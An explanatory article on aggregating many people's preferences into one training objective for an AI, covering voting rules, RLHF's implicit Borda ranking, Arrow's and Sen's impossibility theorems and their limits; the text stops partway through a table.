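# Aggregating many people's preferences into one objective for an AI: voting rules, multi-objective optimisation and their limits

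## What does it take to turn many people's preferences into one objective for an AI?

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning what many people want into a single decision, ranking or goal. Elections are the most familiar case. Social choice theory, the field that studies the problem, goes back to an eighteenth-century dispute between Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet over how to count ballots. The same problem now arises in AI. Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to score well on a single numerical measure of how good its answers are. One model may serve millions of people who disagree about what a good answer is, so whoever builds the measure has to take sides or find a compromise, even if they don't realise they are doing so.

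Some people who tell an AI "I'm struggling with a loss" would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one about how healing takes time. This example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), for which Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked 15,000 people to pick their favourite of four answers to everyday prompts. The samples were nationally representative and came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The average choice tended to fall near the middle between traditional and secular values, but in every country a substantial share of people leaned clearly one way or the other. A separate model for each country would therefore leave much of the conflict unresolved. A separate model for each person would help with replies that mostly concern the user, such as the one about loss, but not with answers that affect other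 people, such as advice on deceiving someone.

### Alternatives, rankings and utilities

Social choice theorists call the options under consideration *alternatives*. For a chatbot, an alternative is usually one possible answer to one prompt. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues point out that people could also vote on probability distributions over answers, or in principle on entire settings of a neural network's parameters, though nobody could judge those settings. Somebody has to draw up the list of alternatives, and an *annotator*, a person whose judgments developers use to train a model, can choose only from that list. When Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models produce sets of four answers to everyday prompts, only 15% of the sets, on average, contained even one answer reflecting traditional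 values.

A *ranking* lists the alternatives from best to worst, and a *preference profile* is the list of everyone's rankings. Rankings carry *ordinal* information, which shows which alternative a person prefers. *Cardinal* information also shows how strongly they prefer it, and is usually written as a *utility*, a number for how well an alternative serves a person. Two users may have the same ranking, with the religious reply first, but different utilities, because one prefers it only slightly while a secular reply would hurt the other. The sum of everyone's utilities measures *welfare*, how well the whole population fares, but it is meaningful only if one person's unit of utility is comparable with another's.

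An *aggregation rule* takes a preference profile, or a set of scores, and returns a collective ranking or choice. At minimum, it should satisfy *unanimity*, also called the Pareto condition, which requires the collective ranking to place one alternative above another whenever everyone prefers it. This condition doesn't determine how to rank two alternatives if even one person disagrees with the rest, and in a large population someone nearly always does.

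### How training on human feedback arrives at one number

The standard method of fitting a language model to people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that OpenAI then used, with small changes, for the first ChatGPT. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers now use RLHF largely for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify, alongside training on example answers and on tasks whose results a computer can check. RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions, and it has three steps.

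The first step is to collect comparisons: annotators see two or more answers to a prompt and say which they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Some developers also let annotators mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but Lambert notes that training often discards this cardinal information and keeps only which answer they preferred.

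Next, developers fit a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each answer y to a prompt x a single number r(x, y). They assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Fitting adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

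In the last step a training algorithm adjusts the model's *policy* π, its probability distribution over answers to each prompt, so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the answers the model gives. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, π_ref; KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A larger β holds the model closer to its start. (Notation varies: Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write 1/β where this formula has β, so in their version a larger β allows more drift.)

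A smaller β makes the trained model less likely to give the answer a minority prefers. The policy that maximises the formula multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer the secular reply to the religious one, and that the starting model gives each reply half the time. The fitted reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The trained model gives the secular reply 60% of the time if β = 1 and 98% of the time if β = 0.1, so in the second case the reply that 40% of annotators prefer appears only 2% of the time.

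No one chooses an aggregation rule in any of these steps. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) observes that RLHF resolves disagreement between annotators "only implicitly" and that developers rarely use explicit voting rules. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that if the labels come from an unrepresentative group of contractors, the resulting policy follows an implicit rule and not society's preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted their model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

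The choice is easy to miss partly because RLHF looks like statistics. Halpern and colleagues describe its underlying assumption that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicts are noisy readings of one shared standard. This is partly right, because people do not always agree with themselves. The training labellers of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days and picked the same answer in 68% of them. The sample is tiny and the tasks differ, so the gap between the two figures is not meaningful, but some apparent disagreement clearly comes from individuals changing their answers.

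Pooled comparisons cannot distinguish uncertainty within annotators from disagreement between them. A 60–40 split can arise because every annotator slightly prefers the same answer but chooses inconsistently, or because 60% are certain of one answer and 40% are certain of the other. The Bradley-Terry model assigns the same reward gap in both cases. A single reward describes everyone fairly well in the first case, but it overrides the preference of 40% of annotators in the second.

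### One set of ballots, three winners

Conitzer and colleagues use a small election to show how much the result depends on the voting rule. It has 23 voters and three alternatives, A, B and C, which could be three answers to the same prompt.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an alternative two points for each voter who ranks it first and one for each voter who ranks it second. A has 8 first places and 4 second places, which makes 20 points. B has 9 and 6, which makes 24. C has 6 and 13, which makes 25, so C wins.

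Instant runoff removes the alternative with the fewest first-place votes and transfers each of its ballots to the voter's next choice. This removes C, which has 6. Four of its ballots go to A and two to B, so A wins 12 to 11.

Ranked pairs compares alternatives two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These results form a *majority cycle*, which means that whichever alternative wins, a majority would have preferred one of the others. Ranked pairs accepts the majorities in order from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. It accepts C over A, then B over C, skips A over B, and elects B.

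There is a reasonable case for each winner. C has the fewest last places, with 4 against 8 for B and 11 for A. A beats B in the final round. B has the most first places and its only defeat is by a single vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reports that the debate between Borda's way of counting and Condorcet's, which is based on head-to-head victories, is still unresolved. In this election, no option meets Condorcet's criterion. Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 shows that no rule for combining rankings avoids every difficulty of this kind.

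A reward model cannot represent the cycle, because no numbers satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Whatever rewards it gives the three answers, its ranking will fail to match at least one of the three majorities. (Idealised RLHF ranks answers as the Borda count does.) Such cycles may not be rare. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows. This cannot hold for every population, because people who all share one ranking never produce a cycle. The result must therefore depend on assumptions about how much preferences vary.

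The ballots also leave out how strongly voters prefer one option to another. Borda points treat every voter's utilities as 2, 1 and 0. Suppose instead that the nine voters who rank B first find C nearly as bad as A and would give it 0.1. C's total then falls from 25 to 16.9, and B has the highest welfare, with 24, even though no voter's ranking has changed.

### Many objectives at once

Multi-objective optimisation comes from engineering, where a design may have to be both light and strong. It starts from scores, and it treats each person, group or value as an objective of its own. Here are invented utilities for four replies to the mourner:

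| Reply | Religious users | Secular users |
|---|---|---|
| Religious | 9 | 1 |
| Secular | 2 | 9 |
| Neutral, warm | 5 | 5 |
| Neutral, curt | 3 | 4 |

The curt reply is worse than the warm one for both groups, so nobody has a reason to want it. The other three make up the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Choosing one reply from the front requires a *scalarisation*, a formula that combines the scores into one number to maximise. Adding the two groups' scores picks the secular reply, with a total of 11. Counting religious users double, perhaps because there are twice as many of them, picks the religious reply. Maximising the lower of the two scores picks the warm neutral reply. In the 23-voter election, if each voter is treated as an objective, the front doesn't rule out any candidate, because A, B and C are each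 somebody's first choice.

Objectives can also be values, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues found that these two conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. They prioritised helpfulness during training but asked labellers to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, in effect weighting the same values differently at each stage.

Their training formula was also a scalarisation. RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tests, so they added a third term, with its own weight, that rewarded the model for still predicting ordinary text well. This greatly reduced the drops in test performance, and labellers liked the answers about as much as before. The earlier version was therefore not on the Pareto front. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* similarly treats such trade-offs as the frontier for a particular training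 recipe, class of model and set of tests, which a better recipe may move.

The two families overlap. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating ethical principles as "voters" that each rank the possible answers. Conversely, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) recasts a social choice problem as optimisation. In the setting it studies, maximising welfare becomes a linear problem over a convex set of possible impacts, and developers can build in social goals other than total welfare.

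### What "acceptable" could mean

People can accept or reject an objective for several reasons, and a theorem that rules out one kind of acceptability may not rule out the others.

Some people care most about the procedure. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the central task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can regard as fair. He adds that voting can add legitimacy because people have then actively endorsed the result. A common minimum requirement is anonymity, which means that the outcome stays the same if two voters swap ballots. All three rules in the 23-voter election meet this requirement, but under each one a majority prefers some other answer to the winner.

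Welfare, by contrast, is a standard for judging outcomes. Gabriel objects to maximising preference satisfaction because preferences are an unreliable guide to what people want, and because maximising takes no account of who gets what. Giving priority to the worst off answers the second objection but not the first.

A stricter demand is that pursuing the objective should not seriously harm anyone, however large the total benefit. Rights work this way. They rule out doing certain things to a person even when everyone else would gain, so they limit the objective and are not added to the total.

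People can also manipulate some rules by misreporting their preferences. Theorists call a rule *strategyproof* if nobody can gain this way, and averaging scores is not strategyproof. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, an annotator thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6 each. Reporting 3 would produce an average of 5, but reporting 0 lowers the average to 4, which is closer to what the annotator wants.

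## What do the impossibility theorems of voting rule out, and what do they leave open?

Borda, Condorcet and their successors studied particular voting rules and compared their faults. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow instead listed properties that any reasonable rule should have and proved that no rule has all of them. Amartya Sen, also an economist, proved a related theorem about individual rights in 1970. People now cite both theorems to argue that no AI can serve everyone, and whether those arguments work depends on exactly what the theorems assume.

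### Arrow's five conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule returns a result for every possible preference profile.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Unanimity*: the collective ranking never overrides a preference that everyone shares.
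- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every profile.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective ranking of two alternatives depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five when there are three or more alternatives. With only two, simple majority voting does.

The election with 23 voters shows how familiar rules fail. Comparing alternatives two at a time and following the majority violates only the social ordering condition, because it produces a cycle in that election. The Borda count always returns a ranking but violates independence. In the same election, it puts C (25 points) above B (24). Suppose that two of the nine voters who rank the alternatives B, C, A move A up to second place. C drops to 23 points, so B wins, even though no voter has changed their mind about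 B and C. Instant runoff and ranked pairs also return rankings, respect unanimity and have no dictator, so the theorem implies that they violate independence too.

Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgments and accepted that a rule need not always satisfy them. Even the condition against dictators is less obvious than its name suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical three-person committee in which one member has no opinions and always copies whoever sits nearest. That member is on the winning side of every majority vote, and so counts as a dictator in Arrow's sense while influencing nobody. The term comes closer to its ordinary meaning when the domain is unrestricted, because the dictator then prevails even when everyone else disagrees.

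### A proof in four steps

In *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Geanakoplos (2005) starts with a rule that meets the other four conditions and finds its dictator by looking for a voter who can single-handedly move an alternative from the bottom of the collective ranking to the top.

Step one shows that if every voter puts B either first or last, the collective ranking must also put B first or last, even if the voters are evenly split. Suppose it didn't. Then some alternative A would be at least as high as B, and B at least as high as some other alternative C. Now suppose every voter moves C above A, which doesn't change how they rank B against either one, since B is at one end of every ballot. By independence, the collective ranking still has A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, so A is at least as high as C. But this contradicts unanimity, which requires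 C to be higher than A because every voter now prefers C.

Step two starts with B last on every ballot, so by unanimity B is last in the collective ranking. The voters then move B from last to first on their ballots, one voter at a time. Once they have all done so, B must be first in the collective ranking. Step one excludes any position in between, so B must jump from last to first in the collective ranking when one particular voter moves it. This voter is called the pivot.

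Step three shows that the pivot decides between A and C. Suppose the pivot ranks A above B above C. Voters who moved before the pivot keep B first, those who come after keep B last, and everyone except the pivot may rank A and C however they like. Every voter ranks A and B as they did just before the pivot's move, when B was last in the collective ranking, so the collective ranking puts A above B. Every voter ranks B and C as they did just after the move, when B was first, so it also puts B above C, and hence A above C. By independence, this result can depend only on how voters rank A and C, and everyone but the pivot could rank those two either way. The pivot therefore decides between A and C, and the same argument covers any other pair that doesn't include B.

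We still need to show that the pivot decides pairs that include B. Repeating the argument with C as the alternative that moves shows that some voter decides between A and B. That voter must be the pivot, because the pivot's move in step two reversed the collective ranking of A and B while every other ballot stayed the same. The pivot therefore decides every pair and is a dictator.

The proof relies mainly on the conditions of unrestricted domain and independence. Unrestricted domain allows the proof to use any set of ballots, and independence allows a result about two alternatives to be carried from one set of ballots to another. Most ways of avoiding the theorem weaken one of these two conditions.

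### Sen's theorem on individual rights

Sen began from the complaint that majority rule is illiberal. If you want pink walls, it should not matter that most people would like them to be white. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) turned this into a condition called minimal liberalism, which requires that at least two people each get to decide between at least one pair of alternatives that differ only in something private to that person. Sen proved that no rule can meet this condition, respect unanimity and still find an acceptable alternative for every preference profile.

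The original example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) sets out their preferences:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Whether Prude reads the book is Prude's business, and Prude would rather nobody read it, so "nobody" beats "Prude". Whether Lewd reads it is Lewd's business, and Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so "Lewd" beats "nobody". Both would rather have Prude read it than have Lewd read it, so by unanimity "Prude" beats "Lewd". Every option therefore loses to another. Having Prude read the book overrides Prude's right, and having nobody read it overrides Lewd's. Letting Lewd read it respects both rights, but both people would prefer that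 Prude read it.

Sen's proof uses neither independence nor a complete collective ranking, so a rule that avoids Arrow's theorem may still be subject to Sen's. The conflict arises only when people care about each other's private affairs. If Prude cared only about what Prude reads and Lewd only about what Lewd reads, they would not both prefer the outcome in which Prude reads the book, and the contradiction would disappear. Where people have such meddlesome preferences, a developer who treats rights as limits on the objective in effect accepts the third outcome, and so sometimes violates unanimity.

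### From the theorems to RLHF

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies both theorems to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule exists for training an AI while treating all annotators equally. He concludes from Sen's theorem that a democratic training process can protect the private ethical preferences of at most one annotator, and that RLHF therefore cannot align one AI with everybody. He recommends that developers publish their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model's properties, or agree on a common rule. He also recommends that they build models for particular groups and purposes, such as a classroom chatbot that avoids racist language under some agreed definition.

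The first conclusion is true, but Arrow's theorem is not the reason. The theorem shows that no rule meets all five conditions, but a rule can still treat people equally, as all three rules in the 23-voter election do. The difficulty is that such rules can choose different winners, as they did there. In Mishra's own example, 30% of annotators rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Mishra says output 1 wins under plurality voting, which counts only first places, but output 2 does, with 45%. Output 1 wins under instant runoff, 55% to 45%, after output 3 is eliminated. The case for publishing the rule still stands because the choice of rule can change the winner, which is true regardless of Arrow's theorem.

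Mishra's version of Sen's example needs a larger correction. It replaces the book with three statements a chatbot might make about a political party: (1) the party is fascist, (2) it is not fascist, and (3) its agenda is complicated and fits neither description. Annotator A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and that this conflicts with unanimity. But the resulting order, 2, 3, 1, has no cycle and respects the annotators' only shared preference, 3 over 1. There would be a contradiction if B's ranking were 1, 2, 3, because both annotators would then prefer 1 to 2, while A's right would put 3 above 1 and B's right would put 2 above 3.

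This correction makes the example logically valid again but hard to believe. Annotator B, who would rather have the chatbot defend the party than stay neutral, must now most prefer that it call the party fascist. Lewd's corresponding preference makes sense because Lewd enjoys the thought of Prude reading the book. If every user receives the same statement about a party, it is also unclear why that statement should be anyone's private business. Sen's theorem applies more naturally when each user gets their own reply and an alternative specifies every user's reply. A conflict then arises only if users hold strong views about other people's replies.

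Mishra goes further and writes that any AI built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Neither theorem supports this. Each shows only that every rule fails for at least one preference profile, not that the people who actually use an AI have such preferences. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that worst-case results like these can rule out methods that work well on realistic data. They add that theoretical guarantees can also be too optimistic, because a method may fail badly when the data change or people start to behave strategically.

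Building models for separate groups does not avoid the theorems either. Both theorems apply even to two people choosing among three answers. Smaller groups help only as far as their members have similar preferences. Conitzer and colleagues also warn that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need one system for everybody, and that AIs with different goals may come into conflict.

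### Ways out and what they cost

Arrow's theorem would show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea only if a voting rule had to meet all of its conditions to be acceptable, and critics have disputed each one. Some political theorists, following William Riker, have taken the theorem to show that the idea is incoherent.

Independence is the condition theorists most often give up. Conitzer and colleagues say the general lesson of the research since Arrow is that a rule using only rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, small ruling groups and individual vetoes. The condition is also less appealing than its name implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Gerry Mackie, based on the American presidential election of 2000. A rule comparing Al Gore with George W. Bush can reasonably ignore what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln,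 but independence also requires it to ignore what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

The drawback is that whoever draws up the list of alternatives gains influence over the result. If the 23 voters had only B and C to choose from, B would win 13 to 10 under any sensible rule. Adding A makes C the Borda winner, although A comes last. In AI training the list usually consists of answers that a model has generated, so the winner can depend on what that model tends to write. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic judgment vs sophists economists and calculators* mentions the further objection that such rules may favour an alternative with broad but mild support over one that a majority strongly prefers. Voters can also exploit the Borda count by ranking a strong rival last. Switching rules would not remove the temptation altogether, since by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite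 theorem every reasonable rule for picking a single winner sometimes rewards misreporting.

Relaxing the demand for a consistent ranking gains little. One could require consistency only of strict collective preferences (if A is above B and B above C, then A is above C) and not of ties. Allan Gibbard proved that the only rules that then meet Arrow's other conditions are oligarchies, in which a group can impose any preference its members all share, and each member can block any strict preference they oppose. If the group includes every voter, A, B and C all tie in the 23-voter election, because every pair has voters on both sides.

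Conitzer and colleagues note that a theorem similar to Arrow's holds for rules that pick only a winner, or only a set of acceptable alternatives. Such limits therefore still apply to a chatbot, which has to give one answer and seldom needs to rank the rest.

Restricting the domain is more promising. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the alternatives can be arranged along a line so that each person has a favourite and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, majority comparisons never form a cycle. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ordered by their favourites. Majority comparison then meets all of Arrow's remaining conditions, provided the domain is varied enough that nobody is always on the winning side.

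The 23-voter election is not single-peaked. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau, 2025) shows the same for the simplest majority cycle. When preferences over three alternatives are single-peaked along a line, no voter ranks the middle one last, but here A, B and C are each last on some ballots. Only four voters put C last, and they rank the alternatives A, B, C. If they changed their ranking to A, C, B, every ballot would fit the line A–C–B. Eight voters would then favour A, six C and nine B. The median voter's favourite would be C, which would beat A by 15 to 8 and B by 14 to 9.

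Developers cannot assume that preferences are single-peaked. Replies to a mourner might fit on a line from religious to secular, but users also care about length, warmth and frankness, and a second consideration is often enough to bring cycles back. Discussion may help, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from List and colleagues (2013) that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked. But annotators who label answers on their own don't get to discuss them.

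Requiring an unrestricted domain may also be inappropriate when the "voters" are values instead of people. Susan Hurley argued in the 1980s that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank any given alternatives in only one way, so a method for weighing criteria need not handle every possible combination of rankings. The argument is weaker for a chatbot, because each prompt brings a new set of answers, which helpfulness and harmlessness may rank differently each time. A developer who wants one procedure that treats all prompts alike will have to handle many patterns of disagreement.

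Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to collect more information than a ranking from each person. If people grade each alternative, say from 0 to 5, a rule can rank the alternatives by their median grades. An alternative's median depends only on its own grades, so adding or removing others can't affect how two alternatives compare. With an odd number of people, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Late in his life, Arrow acknowledged that his theorem doesn't cover grading.

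Median grades can overrule a majority, though. Suppose three annotators grade two replies. The first gives them 4 and 5, the second gives them 1 and 2, and the third gives them 5 and 0. The first reply wins with a median of 4 against 2, although two of the three annotators graded the second reply higher. The method also requires everyone to mean roughly the same thing by a grade. If people may set very different thresholds for a 4, the grades contain no more information than rankings do, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. Sen proved that numerical utilities do not avoid the impossibility either, unless one person's utilities are comparable with another's.

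Language models already choose their words partly at random, which makes lotteries a natural option. The simplest lottery draws one of the 23 voters and adopts that person's whole ranking. The result is always a proper ranking that respects unanimity, and nobody is a dictator before the draw. A form of independence also holds, because the chance that A ranks above B is 12 in 23 whatever anyone thinks of C. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that fairness may be a reason not to always give the same answer to a controversial question, because any single answer leaves out some considerations. But with random choice, two users who ask the same question can get opposite answers, and drawing a single ballot will sometimes produce an answer that nearly everyone rejects. Other lotteries, such as the maximal lottery, reduce the second problem by taking account of majorities.

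### When most answers and most people are missing

Arrow's setting has a fixed list of alternatives and a fixed set of voters who rank all of them, but AI training has neither. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that the possible prompts and answers are unlimited, that each annotator sees only a few of them, and that the annotators may not represent the population. The result must be a function that can score answers nobody has compared. Halpern and colleagues divide this task into three kinds of generalisation: from the answers that annotators judged to new answers, from selected prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to everyone else.

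Independence fits this setting poorly. If a method could rank two answers using only direct comparisons between them, it would have no basis for ranking a pair that nobody had compared, and nearly all the pairs a chatbot must handle are of this kind. A reward model is useful because comparisons of other answers influence its scores. Developers therefore want some dependence on "irrelevant" alternatives, and the practical question is how much is harmful.

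Dai and Fleisig propose a voting model that includes generalisation. They represent each prompt and answer together as a point *a* in a space of text features, and each annotator *i* as a list of weights θᵢ on those features. The annotator's reward for the answer is the weighted sum ⟨θᵢ, *a*⟩. A voting rule is a function *f* that gives every point a score, including points that no annotator has seen. Unanimity requires that if everyone in the population prefers *a* to *a′* by more than a margin ε, *f* scores *a* above *a′* by more than ε. This is stricter than requiring agreement with the annotators in the sample, because it also covers unseen people and unseen answers.

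Their version of Condorcet's criterion unintentionally replaces majority preference with total welfare. It requires *f* to favour *a* over *a′* whenever the population's average reward is higher for *a*, which they describe as capturing majority preference. But if 60% of people prefer *a* by 1 unit and 40% prefer *a′* by 2, the average favours *a′* by 0.2 although most people prefer *a*.

Giving the alternatives this structure does not by itself remove Arrow's problem. If the points for three answers in feature space do not lie on one line, each of the six possible rankings has weights that produce it, so the 23 voters' ballots, including the cycle, can still arise. Most work connecting alignment with social choice still treats the alternatives as an unstructured list, according to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). Dai and Fleisig warn against naively concluding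 from Arrow's theorem that public input is hopeless. In their view, the properties a rule should have depend on what the decision is for.

Theorists usually study the reward model, but users interact with the policy trained on it. Halpern and colleagues also stress that a reward model with good properties need not lead to a policy with the same properties. Suppose that 88% of annotators prefer one answer to another, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2, but that the starting model gives the preferred answer only 1% of the time. With β = 1, training raises that share to about 7%, so the chatbot still gives the less popular answer about 93% of the time, even though the reward model ranks the two answers as most people do.

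Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, asks what happens to Arrow's theorem when a voting rule uses only a sample of people's preferences. The model contains many issues, each with a fixed number of possible outcomes. A mechanism receives a random sample of preferences, each on one issue, and must rank the outcomes for every issue. It can choose only from a limited set of combinations of rankings, just as training can produce only certain kinds of behaviour in a language model.

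When each issue has just two outcomes, the news is good. Qiu's mechanism chooses the permitted combination that agrees with the largest share of the sampled preferences. With high probability it also comes close to the best possible agreement with the whole population, provided that the sample size is at least

(c / ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here ε is the acceptable error, δ is the chance of exceeding it, c is a constant, and V is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the permitted set is. V is the largest number of issues on which the set contains every possible pattern of outcomes. A more flexible set needs more data because it can fit chance features of a particular sample.

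The 23-voter election fits this model if each of its three pairs counts as an issue. There are eight possible patterns of results, but two of them are cycles, so only the six consistent rankings are permitted and V is 2. The 23 voters make 69 pairwise judgments in all. Following the majority on every pair would agree with 12 + 13 + 15 = 40 of them, but those results form a cycle, which is forbidden. The best permitted ranking, B above C above A, agrees with 39, so requiring consistency reduces agreement by one judgment out of 69. The mechanism still puts B above A although 12 of the 23 voters prefer A, and extra data would not change that.

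Qiu proves a counterpart of Arrow's theorem for issues with three or more outcomes. If every combination of rankings is permitted, no mechanism can meet all three of these conditions with a probability that approaches one as the sample grows: it respects unanimity, its ranking of two outcomes depends only on the population's preferences between those two, and it settles on one order for them unless the population is split exactly in half. The theorem needs no condition against dictators, because a mechanism that receives only anonymous samples cannot give any one person special weight. The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal blocs, each with a shared ranking. No two outcomes can then be tied, so with enough data the mechanism behaves like an ordinary voting rule with the blocs as voters, and Arrow's theorem applies.

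Qiu's stronger theorem covers cases where only some combinations are permitted. It depends on whether the mechanism can reorder outcomes on one issue without changing anything else. Qiu calls the order "u above v" *privileged* if switching to it from "v above u" always turns one permitted combination into another. The impossibility holds whenever some issue has privileged orders that form a loop of three or more outcomes, such as u above v, v above w and w above u.

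Qiu illustrates this with a jury that recommends acquittal, community service or prison for several defendants. One defendant stole $5,000 and another $50,000, and the jury will not punish the first more harshly than the second. For the first defendant, moves towards leniency are always permitted but moves towards severity may not be, so the privileged orders all run one way and form no loop. A third defendant, charged with an unrelated fraud, may receive the three outcomes in any order, which creates a loop and therefore the impossibility. The impossibility also applies to a language model if training can teach it any order of three answers on one topic without changing its behaviour on others. The converse is only partly settled. Qiu shows that for every pattern of privileged orders without a loop, at least one set of combinations allows a mechanism to meet all the conditions, but whether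 every such set does remains open.

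## Which voting rule does training on human feedback already apply?

Under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. Fitting the reward model gives each answer a number, and these numbers order the answers by Borda score even if annotators share no single scale of quality.

### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda count

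Take one prompt with a finite list of possible answers, and write P(y ≻ z) for the share of the population that prefers answer y to answer z. Suppose developers know all these shares, give every pair equal weight, and may assign any reward to any answer. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model then means choosing the rewards r that minimise

L(r) = − Σ P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different answers and σ is the logistic function.

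At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each reward is zero. Each rival answer z contributes two terms that involve r(y), one for the people who prefer y and one for those who prefer z. The derivative of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), so together the two terms contribute

−P(y ≻ z) · [1 − σ(r(y) − r(z))] + P(z ≻ y) · σ(r(y) − r(z))

This simplifies to σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z), because the two shares add up to one. Summing over all rivals and setting the total to zero gives

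Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y ≻ z)

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, the total share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. The left-hand side is the fitted model's prediction of that total. The fitted model therefore gets every answer's total right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

The last step is to show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Adding ½ to both sides lets the sum on the left include y, since σ(0) = ½. That sum then equals f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all answers z. The function f is the same for every answer, and it increases with t because each of its terms does. So one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

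An answer that wins every comparison has no finite best reward, because raising its reward always improves the fit. A small penalty on large rewards, (λ/2) Σ r(y)², keeps the reward finite. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the penalty adds λ · r(y) to the left-hand side of the equation. That term also increases with r(y), so the ranking is still the Borda ranking.

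Halpern and colleagues trace the equation between predicted and actual totals to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did others later. These early versions assumed that the comparisons came from a Bradley-Terry model, in which case the answer with the higher reward in any pair also wins the majority vote. The result matters more when that assumption is false. Anderson and colleagues stated it in nearly its modern form, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied it to RLHF with annotators who disagree.

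Real reward models meet the conditions only roughly. Developers have a few comparisons for each prompt, and one network scores every answer to every prompt. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that with unrestricted rewards, the Borda count guarantees unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers one answer to another, it ranks that answer higher. A reward model of limited capacity can fail to do even this.

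### What the Borda count favours

For the 23 voters, the fitted rewards are −0.175 for A, 0.058 for B and 0.117 for C. (Only the gaps matter, so the average can be zero.) The predictions differ from the votes as follows:

| Comparison | Share of voters | Fitted model |
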